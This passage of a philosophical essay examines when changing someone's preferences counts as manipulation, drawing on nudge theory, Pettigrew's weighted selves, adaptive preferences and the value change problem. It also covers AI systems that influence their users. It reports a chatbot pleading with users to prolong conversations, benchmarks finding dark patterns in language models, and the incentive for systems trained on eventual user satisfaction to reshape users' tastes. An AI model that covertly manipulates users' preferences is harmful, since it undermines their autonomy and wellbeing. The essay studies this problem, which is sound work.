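It helps to separate what happened to the user from who is to blame. In Klenk's cyborg example, we can describe the effect on Othello without deciding what Iago is. The designers' negligence matters more in deciding whom to hold responsible. There may be no single person who intended the result, since one team may have chosen the target, another trained the model and a third approved its release.

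### Four markers of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues propose four markers that researchers could use to study manipulation by AI systems:

- incentive: influencing people in a certain way improves the system's score in training
- intent: the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its influence will serve its objective
- covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them
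- harm: the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been

Incentives, intent, covertness and harm are all hard to measure. A system may have an incentive to influence people but never learn to act on it. To look for intent, researchers could change what the behaviour achieves. For example, if a chatbot's pleading no longer prolonged conversations, and the chatbot stopped pleading after more training, this would suggest that it had pleaded because doing so prolonged them. To test for covertness, researchers could ask people whether they noticed the influence, but the question may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, researchers would have to know what the person would have been like without the system, and decide which changes are bad.

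Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. Like Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, they class open influence as either persuasion or coercion. The farewell experiment is a problem for this view. People could see that the chatbot's messages were meant to keep them talking, and many objected, but they had a button to end the conversation, so the chatbot did not coerce them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

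Later tests examine what systems say and how it affects people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that one such test, DarkBench, found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 language models. Another, ImpactBench, simulates longer conversations to assess outcomes for people. Such tests can detect a chatbot that pleads with its users, but researchers would have to follow those users for months to find out whether it changes their tastes. *AI Watchdog* also cites evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design may still report that it influenced them, which is a further reason not to identify manipulation by covertness alone.

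### Where most accounts agree

Most accounts would agree that a company manipulates someone's taste if it deliberately exploits a mistake or weakness of hers, hides what it is doing, and chooses the method only because it works on her. The case is clearer if she would object to the method once she understood it. Most would also agree that a company does not manipulate her if it openly shows her what a product is like, gives her a fair view of the alternatives and leaves her free to refuse, even if her taste changes completely. The accounts disagree when only some of these conditions hold, for example when a chatbot pleads openly or a feed exploits her tiredness though nobody planned it.

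## Judging a changed preference by the person's own verdict before and after

Whether an influence was manipulative and whether the person is better off with her new preference are separate questions. One way to answer the second is to let her judge. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein wrote that they wanted to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". An influence passes this "as judged by themselves" test if the people it affects would judge that it left them better off.

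The judgement is hypothetical. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that we work out what the person would say after the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needed and no lapses of reasoning or willpower. She should consider both whether she is glad of her choice and whether she is glad that someone nudged her, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

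To imagine a person without lapses of reasoning, we have to know what counts as a lapse. Suppose a nudge gets a man to raise his monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. He had been paying less because he cares very little about his life after retirement. If that is an error, he would approve of the nudge once we corrected the error, but if it is simply one of his values, he would object. Theorists of rationality disagree about such cases, and Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the view of the person being nudged.

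### Sunstein's three kinds of case

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, classifies nudges by what the person wanted beforehand. Some nudges help people act on a clear prior preference. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, which he is glad to get. Sunstein compares this kind of nudge to a GPS device, which finds a route to the destination the driver has chosen.

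Other people have a self-control problem. Ted, for example, wishes he could stop smoking but has never managed it. When the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he quits because he can't bear to look at them. He would have welcomed the pictures beforehand and is glad of them afterwards.

The test is harder to use when the nudge creates the preference. In one example, Mary's default health plan is cheap and limited, and she likes it and has no wish to switch. If her default had been an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have liked that one just as much. Both defaults pass the test, so the test can't show which is better. Sunstein thinks we then have to look directly at people's welfare, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

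A nudge can also replace an existing preference. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer puts salad and fruit at the front of the cafeteria. Now she eats those and likes them. Sunstein points out that the new display would have failed the test if she had disliked the salad, so the test can still rule out some nudges. But he admits that her approval may not be entirely comforting if the designer produced it, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

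### Is there a true preference to consult?

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden thinks the test has two meanings. He accepts it for people like Ted, who themselves say they are failing to do what they want. Thaler's dinner guests, for example, thanked him when he noticed them filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl away. But Sugden doubts that such cases are common enough to support most of the nudges in Thaler and Sunstein's book.

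In other cases the judge is an idealised version of the person. Sugden imagines a man who has eaten fatty food for years and believes his diet is sensible. Experts think he is making a mistake, and they attribute to him a "latent" preference for healthier food that he would reveal if he reasoned perfectly. Sugden and his colleagues describe this as imagining a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and they see no good psychological evidence for such an agent. People choose different dishes when a cafeteria rearranges its display, and they might still do so with full information and perfect self-control. If so, correcting their errors would not uncover a single true preference.

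Sunstein replied that people often have prior preferences that they fail to satisfy through ignorance or bias. He also denied that the test was meant to escape the charge of paternalism. He and Thaler accept a mild paternalism about means, and the test limits what a paternalist may do. In an online survey he ran of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had a problem with self-control.

Sugden objected that the question covered any problem, however small, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He suggested counting how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button". In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who could set limits on their apps did so, which suggests that Sunstein is right about phones, at least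 among volunteers.

Sugden has a stronger case when preferences depend on how someone presents the options. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sunstein assumes Thomas will be content with his decision. But if Thomas reads a website about the risks just before surgery, he may wish he had refused. His later judgement changes with what he has just read, so there is no single verdict by which to assess the decision.

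The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts this criticism and gives up the test. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he describes a nearly diabetic friend who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at dinner and regrets it in the morning. On his view, she made a mistake because that much mousse is bad for most people like her, and we can say so without deciding whether her true preference was the one she had at dinner or at breakfast. Such rules of thumb can justify putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria, since anyone who wants mousse can still take it.

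Hausman admits that his rules avoid the hard questions about what wellbeing is. This does little harm when almost everyone agrees about the benefit, as they do about health. But we have no comparable rule for judging whether most people are better off loving jazz or loving pop.

### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, in a way nothing else could, and also changes her core preferences. Becoming a parent is the standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as another. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had that very child, and that a person's higher-order preferences can change as well. We therefore can't assume that her second-order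 preferences will stay fixed while we use them to judge her other preferences.

Suppose a government nudges a man who would rather remain child-free into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. But as Paul and Sunstein pointed out in 2019, he would also have been glad to be left alone. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test is indeterminate for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think comparing welfare directly may settle such cases, although there are serious questions about whether the two lives can be measured on a common scale.

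In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) had already examined the same reasoning when people apply it to themselves. She begins with an evening when she could either work on a paper or see a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should. The reasoning seems good in this case. However, a fourteen-year-old could also predict, correctly, that if she had a baby now she would love the child and be glad she had it, and that would be a bad reason to have a baby at her age.

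Harman thinks the young mother's later gladness would be reasonable then but unreasonable now, because only then would there be a particular child for her to love. She therefore rejects the principle that people should already have any reasonable preference they expect to have later, even if they will be no worse informed by then. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change with whom we love.

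Expecting to be glad is still often good evidence for a choice. Harman will be glad she worked on her paper because working on it is the better choice. The evidence is poor if the gladness would come from an attachment that the choice itself creates, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. It is also poor if the gladness would be unreasonable, as when someone takes a drug that makes her ruin her life and feel pleased about it.

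We also can't solve the problem by picking whichever choice would make a person gladder. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. But if she had the child, she would be gladder of it than she would ever be of having stopped at four, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence does.

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) asks whether "you'll be glad I did it" can justify a decision made for someone else. Such a decision is closer to what a company does when it shapes its users' tastes. Her most striking example is an old French circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically, but his gratitude does not justify what his father did.

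Howard and Harman disagree about another case, in which hearing parents decide whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that provides a form of hearing. Harman believes they should choose the implant, even though they could reasonably be glad later if they did not. Howard does not accept that being deaf is worse. She objects to reasoning from the parents' later gladness because parents who chose the implant could also predict that they would be glad. In her view, people's later attitudes can help to justify a decision only if we consider all the relevant futures, including those in which we decided differently.

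### Pettigrew's two parents

Requiring the person's approval both before and after the change is a natural repair. The nudge would then fail the test, because the man who preferred to stay child-free would not approve of it in advance. But Pettigrew shows that approval at both times is not enough. He describes two people deciding whether to adopt, and gives a number for how much each person would value the life that follows from each choice.

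| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Neither person's values change if he stays child-free. Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood before he adopts, by 128 to 120, and still prefers it afterwards, by 12 to 8. He would therefore approve of a nudge towards adoption at both times. Yet adopting would leave him with a life he values at only 12, while staying child-free would leave him with one he values at 120, with a slight regret about not being a parent. His preferences don't show this loss because they only rank the two lives against each other at each time, and adopting lowers the value he gives to both.

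Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves who may disagree. Whoever decides now is deciding for all of them. The value that one self gives to a life is its "local utility". The person should decide by "global utility", which for two selves is

*G* = (1 − *w*)*u*<sub>now</sub> + *wu*<sub>later</sub>.

Here *u*<sub>now</sub> is the value his present self would give that life, *u*<sub>later</sub> is the value his later self in that life would give it, and *w* is the later self's share of the weight. Suppose *w* is one quarter, which leaves three quarters for the present self.

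For Happy Parent, life as a parent scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The child-free life scores 12, since he would value it at 12 throughout. For Unhappy Parent, life as a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and the child-free life scores 120.

On Pettigrew's revised test, a nudge is legitimate only if the option it promotes has the higher global utility both before and after. Suppose each man, once he has adopted, gives three quarters of the weight to his new self. Parenthood then scores 98 for Happy Parent and 41 for Unhappy Parent, while not adopting still scores 12 and 120 respectively. The nudge towards adoption therefore passes for Happy Parent and fails for Unhappy Parent. This repairs the test for Unhappy Parent, because the score for parenthood now includes how little he would value his life as a parent.

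The result for Happy Parent is harder to accept. His case was the original objection to the test, because it seemed wrong for a government to nudge him into a life he did not want. Pettigrew now allows that nudge if the weights the man gives his present and later selves support it. Parenthood comes out ahead if his later self gets more than one thirtieth of the weight, so the nudge could be legitimate even if he regarded the parent he would become as almost a stranger.

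### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks a person making a choice may decide, within limits, how much weight to give each of their past, present and future selves. He thinks they should normally give each self at least some weight, and may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will affect most. They may give less to a self they do not identify with, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent.

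Anyone who wants to nudge a person has to discover these weights from what the person says, how they have chosen before and how similar people choose. Many people have never thought about the matter, so they may have no weights to discover. Pettigrew would still allow a nudge if there were strong evidence that the person would set weights that favour it, but not if they would have set them the other way or in no particular way.

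Pettigrew objects to such a nudge because a government would be shaping its citizens' goals, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. His objection is not that the nudge violates autonomy. On one common view, a person is autonomous if she endorses her goals and how she came by them, and the new parent might well endorse his. Pettigrew suggests that the same objection may apply to any actor with great power over a person's life. A large platform might be such an actor, and it would also have a financial interest in how it estimated its users' weights.

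### Comparing one self with another

Pettigrew's sums require the 8 in Happy Parent's first row and the 128 in the second to be on the same scale. We can't tell from Happy Parent's choices whether they are, just as we can't with the jazz listener's old and new tastes. If we divide his later self's numbers by 32, that self's preferences stay the same, but parenthood is worth only 4 to him. Parenthood then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4 = 7, which is less than 12, so the nudge fails.

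In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve considers whether a person's preferences about his own preferences could provide a common scale. He describes a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. Under each set of preferences, the worst combination of circumstances and tastes scores 0 and the best scores 1. A combination scores 0.8 if the person would be indifferent between it and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

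| | By his artist's preferences | By his banker's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's tastes | 0.8 | |
| Successful banker with a banker's tastes | 0.3 | 1 |

If we judge each life by the preferences he would have while living it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This leaves out how much he now wants to remain someone who cares about art. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, his welfare falls to 0.3, and we go on judging the banker by values he has given up. Voorhoeve argues that averaging the two combines the faults of both. Suppose he had spent thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker. If we weighted his preferences by time, evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for him even if, as a banker, he saw no value in them.

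The scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem of comparison either. It assumes that the best life for the artist and the best life for the banker are equally good, and nothing in either set of preferences shows that. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues more generally that preferences of this kind cannot be the basis for comparing different people's wellbeing. Some economists had thought they could, because they believed everyone must have the same ones. But even the artist and the banker, who are the same person at different times, have different ones.

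Voorhoeve would instead measure welfare with a list of things that people with very different values recognise as good, such as health, leisure, friendship and success in one's main projects. His list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the tastes they want to have. Critics object that one list for everyone fails to respect each person's own view of her good. He replies that once preferences can change, measuring how well they are satisfied doesn't fully respect that view either.

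### Creating a very satisfied future self

A persuader could exploit Pettigrew's method, because a later self who is satisfied enough can outweigh any objection from the present self. The jazz listener's old self valued jazz at 10 and pop at 4. If her later self gets a quarter of the weight, the service passes by making her value pop at more than 28. If her later self gets only a tenth, the threshold rises to 64. Lowering the weight makes the persuader's task harder but never impossible. Training an AI system to maximise its users' eventual satisfaction would create the same incentive to change their preferences.

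The method does prevent the service from benefiting by making the listener hate jazz, because the score for a life with jazz depends on how she would have valued it if she had kept her old tastes.

Limiting the scale would also help. On Voorhoeve's scale, no later self can score above 1. If the artist gives the banker a quarter of the weight, becoming a banker scores ¾ × 0.3 + ¼ × 1 = 0.475, well below the 0.8 for staying as he is. Becoming a banker would score higher only if the banker had more than five sevenths of the weight. But this protection depends on the doubtful assumption that the best life is equally good for both selves. A persuader could also give people tastes that are very easy to satisfy completely.

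Pettigrew has other defences, but they don't come from the arithmetic. People may ignore a later self whose values are abhorrent, but loving pop is not abhorrent. His objection to powerful actors shaping people's goals is more useful here, but it applies only when people have not set their weights and would not have set them in the persuader's favour. It therefore gives less protection to someone who has chosen to give her future selves a lot of weight than to someone who has never thought about it.

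### Verdicts on the music listener

If the service really did change the listener's taste from jazz to pop, the standards disagree about whether that was acceptable:

| Standard | Verdict on her change of taste |
|---|---|
| Her judgement afterwards | Passes, unless she objects to having been steered |
| Her judgement before and after | Fails, because she would have refused beforehand |
| Weighted selves, with a quarter on the later self | Fails, with 5.25 for pop and 10 for jazz |
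| Rules of thumb about what benefits most people | No verdict on jazz against pop |
| A list of widely recognised goods | Depends on her health, friendships and so on, and on whether she could have kept her taste for jazz |

For the reasons Harman and Howard give, her approval afterwards is weak evidence. She would probably have been just as glad to go on loving jazz, and she may be glad of the change only because she now likes pop.

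With these figures, the weighted method gives the same verdict whatever weights we use, because even her new self values pop at only 9. If we double her new self's numbers, which is consistent with her choices, pop wins once that self gets more than three sevenths of the weight. The verdict is therefore no more reliable than the assumption about scale.

The verdict is simpler if her taste did not change. If she learned that pop has the inventive harmony she loves, the service passes both before and after, because we imagine her earlier self with the same information. If she is playing short songs on impulse, it fails at both times, however often she plays them, because we imagine her without the lapse of willpower. It also fails if it only made jazz harder to reach, since she would rather have had easy access to both jazz and pop.

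Requiring approval in advance rules out some changes that people would later welcome. A boy who hates the idea of piano lessons may come to love Bach because his parents made him go. He would have refused beforehand, so the lessons fail the test just as the music service does, but most people would think his parents had done him good. Any difference between the boy and the listener must lie in something other than their verdicts before and after, because both would have refused and both are now glad.

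## Judging a changed preference by how it was formed

If the boy's piano lessons were acceptable and the listener's music service was not, the reason may be the way each taste came about.

### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1982) uses the story to argue against utilitarianism, which he takes to judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, nothing is lost if someone keeps the fox from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

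Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to the available options without the person intending it, or, as he puts it, behind the person's back. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone notices that she is frustrated and deliberately tries to change what she wants, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A man in a mediocre marriage might, without knowing why, start to see faults in all the women who once rejected him, which is an adaptive preference of the kind called sour grapes. He would be engaged in character planning if he instead made an effort to appreciate his wife's good qualities. Elster thinks planning can make people more satisfied without making them less autonomous. Adaptation usually works by making people think less of what they can't have, and it tends to go too far, so that they want even less than they could get.

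If the service put jazz behind four menus, the music listener might adapt in this way and sincerely come to find jazz dull. A listener who had not adapted would still love jazz and complain about the menus.

To tell adaptation from learning, Elster asks whether the preference reverses when the old situation returns. Suppose a farm labourer who wanted to stay in the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If he moves back and soon prefers the countryside again, he was probably adapting to wherever he lived. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something there. Elster admits that the test is fallible, because an addiction can also survive the return, and further learning can reverse a learned preference. If the listener's love of jazz revives once the service makes jazz easy to find, she had probably adapted. If it doesn't revive, she may have learned to like pop or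 have a habit she can't break.

Elster also tentatively proposes that, if a person's preferences are autonomous, a change in her options should not reverse her preference between any two alternatives. When the fox gives up on grapes, he may stop caring whether he gets raspberries or strawberries, but he shouldn't switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In Elster's example of a violation, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he would rather be a guard than a free man. The condition only makes sense if the person's information stays the same, since someone who discovers that raspberries make her ill has a good reason to switch.

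### Contentment and autonomy

Elster's main case is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that villagers' life satisfaction is 10. Industry makes them richer, but their wants grow faster than their incomes, and their satisfaction falls to 8. They would refuse to go back, because village life would now rate only 5 when judged by their new wants. They might say, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things," but they would be miserable without them.

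A utilitarian who can compare these totals must conclude that the villagers should have stayed as they were. A utilitarian who has only the villagers' rankings can't reach an answer, because each way of life ranks higher when judged by the wants that go with it. Elster rejects the first conclusion and thinks the lack of an answer in the second case makes the theory useless as a guide. He argues that industry freed people from adaptive preferences, and that a gain in autonomy can be worth some loss of satisfaction. He concedes that his argument has a gap, since some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations rather than larger wants. Still, the example suggests that users may be content with a product because it has shrunk their wants.

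Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous want. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that without a definition, Elster cannot explain what is wrong with adaptation or why character planning is better. Being unconscious is not enough to make adaptation objectionable, because people seldom cultivate hunger or sleepiness on purpose either. Following a second-order desire is also not enough to make planning better. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If she trains herself to enjoy washing them, she is following her second-order desire, but that desire may itself be a case of sour grapes.

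Colburn's own explanation is that adaptation involves covert influence. An influence is covert, in his sense, if it can explain a person's preference only as long as she is unaware of it. In one of his examples, taken from Crisp, a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. The audience think they want ice cream because it is delicious. If they find out about the pictures, they will either start to resist the craving or come up with their own reasons for having ice cream, and in neither case will the pictures alone explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because they are too high. Character planning isn't covert, since the planner knows what she is doing.

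Colburn's account improves on Elster's, but it covers less of what digital products do than one might expect. Hearing a song twenty times may make a listener fond of it, and she may stay just as fond of it after someone tells her why. She didn't notice the influence, but it didn't depend on her not noticing, so it was not covert in Colburn's sense. Colburn claims only that covert influence is one thing that undermines a person's independence, so other kinds of influence may undermine it too.

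### Deprived people and their preferences

Adaptation matters most where people have very little. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, observes that someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can still be happy if she has learned to have "realistic" desires. Sen therefore refuses to measure wellbeing by happiness or satisfied desire. He and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which assesses wellbeing by what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, begins her chapter on the subject with a woman's account of a doctor who was upset by the filth in the women's quarters. He assumed that the women suffered from it constantly, but the woman explains that neglect does not seem unjust to people who think little of themselves, so it causes them no pain.

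In a 2011 book, the philosopher Serene Khader warns outsiders against ignoring what deprived people say they want, even if those people's contentment can mislead. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, describes three mistakes she thinks outsiders make. First, they assume that a person fully prefers what she chose, when she may only be making the best of bad options. Second, they overlook forced trade-offs. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the danger of HIV may understand the danger and accept it because she would otherwise lose her income and physical safety. Third, they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

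Observers can easily mistake a lack of alternatives for a preference when they judge someone's use of technology. A man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may prefer it to human company, or he may have nobody else to talk to.

Khader (2009) also rejects the idea that what is wrong with adaptive preferences is a lack of autonomy, arguing that it leads people to identify the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that was formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and that we believe the person might be persuaded to change if she examined it and had better conditions. Take a woman who always gives her sons most of the food and says she needs little. Elster would ask what went on in her mind, whereas Khader would ask whether she is undernourished, whether food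 is scarce or unfairly shared in her household, and whether she might change her mind if there were more food and she could talk the matter over.

This definition doesn't require the woman to be irrational or unaware of her reasons, so an aid worker can use it without first diagnosing her. The reviewer objects that Khader draws a factual conclusion from a moral premise. The claim that people's preferences are not their own could be true even if it is disrespectful to tell them so. The objection seems logically right, but a definition that depends on knowing what people are thinking may be of little use to an institution deciding how to act, even if the definition is correct.

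### Would she reject it if she knew?

The philosopher John Christman kept the link with autonomy and held that whether a preference is autonomous depends on its history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions. The first, which Aylsworth applies to advertising, is that the person did not resist the desire's development when paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, regards this attention to history as a crucial advance on earlier theories, in which autonomy depended only on whether a person's higher-order desires endorsed her lower-order ones.

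On this account, the listener's love of pop is her own if she would have let it develop had she watched every step the service took. She need not have planned it, so most of the tastes that people pick up from friends and neighbours without thinking about it also count as their own.

In the hardest cases, someone has altered the standards a person uses to reflect on their preferences. The philosopher Alfred Mele devised the best-known case. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does almost nothing else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy. She thinks hard about her new way of life and endorses it completely.

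Ann and Beth now have the same values and are equally good at reflecting on them, so if autonomy depended only on a person's present state, either both would be autonomous or neither would. Most people would say that only Ann is. Mele uses pairs of people like this, who differ only in their histories, to argue that moral responsibility depends on history as well.

Christman's first condition gives the right answer if we ask Beth the night before, since she would surely have resisted the change. If we ask her in the morning, she may be grateful for it. His second condition doesn't obviously help, because nothing inhibits her reflection, although she now reflects with Ann's values. The version in his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, faces a greater difficulty. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it counts a person as autonomous if sustained reflection would not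 alienate her from her way of life, and Beth is not alienated at all.

We should therefore use the standards Beth had before the brainwashing. This works well for a change made in one night. It works less well for Friedman's obedient wife, whose upbringing gave her the only standards she has ever had. It could also fail for the listener if the service changed her standards gradually.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers imaginary adults who have just come into existence and so have no history. Such cases raise the question of whether a responsible person needs a history of the right kind or only has to lack one of the wrong kind. The second requirement is easier to apply to preferences. No one could show that she grew up free of influence, but under this requirement we would only have to rule out certain histories, such as Beth's. We would then need a list of the wrong kinds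 of history, which could plausibly include Colburn's covert influence, and a reason for including each one.

### The value change problem

Not every influence on people's values is suspect. A music service that played the jazz lover only jazz for the rest of her life would protect her taste from its influence, but it would also keep her from discovering other music. The researcher Nora Ammann calls this general difficulty the value change problem. According to the abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

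Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, first argues that values really do change. People have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they cannot already have a view about all of them. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a strong state that keeps the peace. If either could happen, her early feelings did not settle her later values, which counts against the objection that adult values are already present in a child in hidden form and merely unfold.

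Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change:

- In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one. Anna stops eating meat because she has changed her mind about the moral importance of animals.
- In development, a person gains a value without losing any. Bob has always valued courage and comes to value compassion as well.
- In refinement, a value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

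Some apparent changes belong to none of these. Someone who loses interest in a yellow box when she learns that it has no chocolates left has changed only a derived preference. Ammann considers the objection that all changes are like this, so that a man who comes to love poetry has only found a new source of pleasure. Stigler and Becker would say much the same about music. The objection requires every new interest to serve a fixed underlying value, and Ammann thinks it unrealistic that people are born with such a complete set of values.

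These categories describe what changed, and any of the three kinds of change could come about by fair or unfair means. Still, the case that seems to need the most care is when a new preference replaces an old one. If the listener learns to love pop and still loves jazz, she can compare the two and complain if she dislikes how the service is changing her taste. But if pop replaces jazz, she no longer has the love of jazz that would have led her to complain.

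For Ammann, the legitimacy of a preference change depends largely on how far the person directs it herself and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects that jazz has something he can't yet hear, and listens for weeks until he hears it. The second joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. A recommender system shows the third a stream of videos about jazz. The first change is legitimate, the second is not, and the third falls in between. The third person never set out to change, and the system serves its owner's interests, but its influence is much weaker than the cult's.

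This standard doesn't clearly favour the piano lessons over the music service. The boy could not stop his lessons, while the listener could have cancelled her subscription at any time. But the boy knew exactly what his parents were doing, and the lessons made him a better judge of music. Ammann treats her account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. She also accepts that it would sometimes rule out actions with good results, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

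In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a broader test for AI systems. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and that leave them more capable of acting under uncertainty. The test considers both how the values formed and whether the person endorses them, which makes it harder to pass by manipulating her approval. But these criteria can conflict, as they do for Beth, whose values are coherent and sincerely endorsed. Kanwal and Tran also describe the task as governing how preferences develop, and whoever governs this will have to decide which criteria take priority.

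### Standards for the content of a good life

A preference can form through a faultless process and still be bad for the person who has it. Suppose a woman knows exactly how a companion chatbot works, freely chooses it over her friends and slowly loses touch with all of them. Colburn and Christman might find nothing wrong with how her preference formed. Someone with an objective standard of a good life, which counts some things as good for people whether or not they want them, could still object that she is missing friendship. Philosophers call a view perfectionist if it uses such a standard to guide how institutions treat people, as Khader's does. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum relies on the idea of adaptive preferences without ever clearly explaining it.

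Critics say that such standards are paternalistic, since they let other people overrule a woman about her own life. Khader replies that her conception of flourishing is vague and minimal, and that institutions should work out the details with the people concerned. This answers much of the charge, because a woman who helps decide what would improve her life is not simply subject to someone else's ideal. Khader admits that people who really do not want to flourish remain a difficult case. Her reply also depends on institutions talking with the people they affect. An aid worker in a village can do this, but a company with a hundred million users can't easily do so, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

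Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, sets requirements for the options a person has, but not for which one she prefers. On this view, the chatbot user's preference would stand if she had a real chance of human company. This approach is less intrusive, though someone still has to decide which options everyone ought to have.

Standards based on process face a milder form of the same charge, since it can be insulting to tell a contented person that her taste is not really hers. They are still needed because objective standards, like Hausman's rules of thumb, do not rank jazz against pop.

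### A secret love of exercise

In this invented case, the makers of a fitness app discover that a rhythm too quiet to notice makes people enjoy exercise if it plays while they move. It works only on people who don't know about it. The company adds it to the app's music and tells nobody. Martin downloads the app to count his steps. He has always hated exercise and has often wished that he didn't. A year later he loves running, sleeps well and has made friends at a running club. He has deleted the app and still loves running. He believes he took to running because it clears his head.

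This is a success by most standards based on the result. Martin is glad of his new taste, and he would have welcomed it beforehand. He has gained health and friendship, which appear on almost any list of objective goods. Khader would not call his preference adaptive, because it helps him flourish.

Elster would condemn what the company did, since he thinks autonomy alone is reason enough to reject the deliberate manipulation of other people's wants. Colburn would say that Martin lacks independence as long as the hidden rhythm really explains his taste. Ammann's standard also counts against the company, because Martin could not slow or stop a process he knew nothing about. Christman would say that Martin's love of running is his own if he would have welcomed the whole process had he watched it happen, but not if he would have objected to it.

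In Pettigrew's version of the "as judged by themselves" test, Martin must also be glad that someone steered him, knowing how they did it. He might be delighted that he loves running but furious about the rhythm, so it is less clear than it first appears that the company passes the test.

Someone can object to how Martin came to love running without having to conclude that the love should be removed. Removing it would be a second interference and would leave him worse off. The company could instead tell him what it did. If he thinks it over and keeps running because he values his health and his friends, his preference has a new explanation, which he knows about, though he could still complain about how it began.

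Even if the rhythm had to stay secret to work, the company could have asked Martin in advance whether he would accept a hidden technique for making exercise more enjoyable, without telling him which one or when. It had little reason not to ask if he would have said yes. If he would have said no, the company overruled him about his own mind, and anyone who defends it by citing his health and his friends has to explain why those benefits entitled it to do so.

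## Objectives for AI systems that can change their users' preferences

Developers who train an AI system choose a score for it to maximise. If the system can change what its users want, they also have to choose which of the users' preferences the score should reflect. These could be the preferences users had before the system influenced them, the ones they have at each moment, or the ones they end up with. A developer who trains only on what users say afterwards is in effect judging a changed preference by whether users approve of it afterwards.

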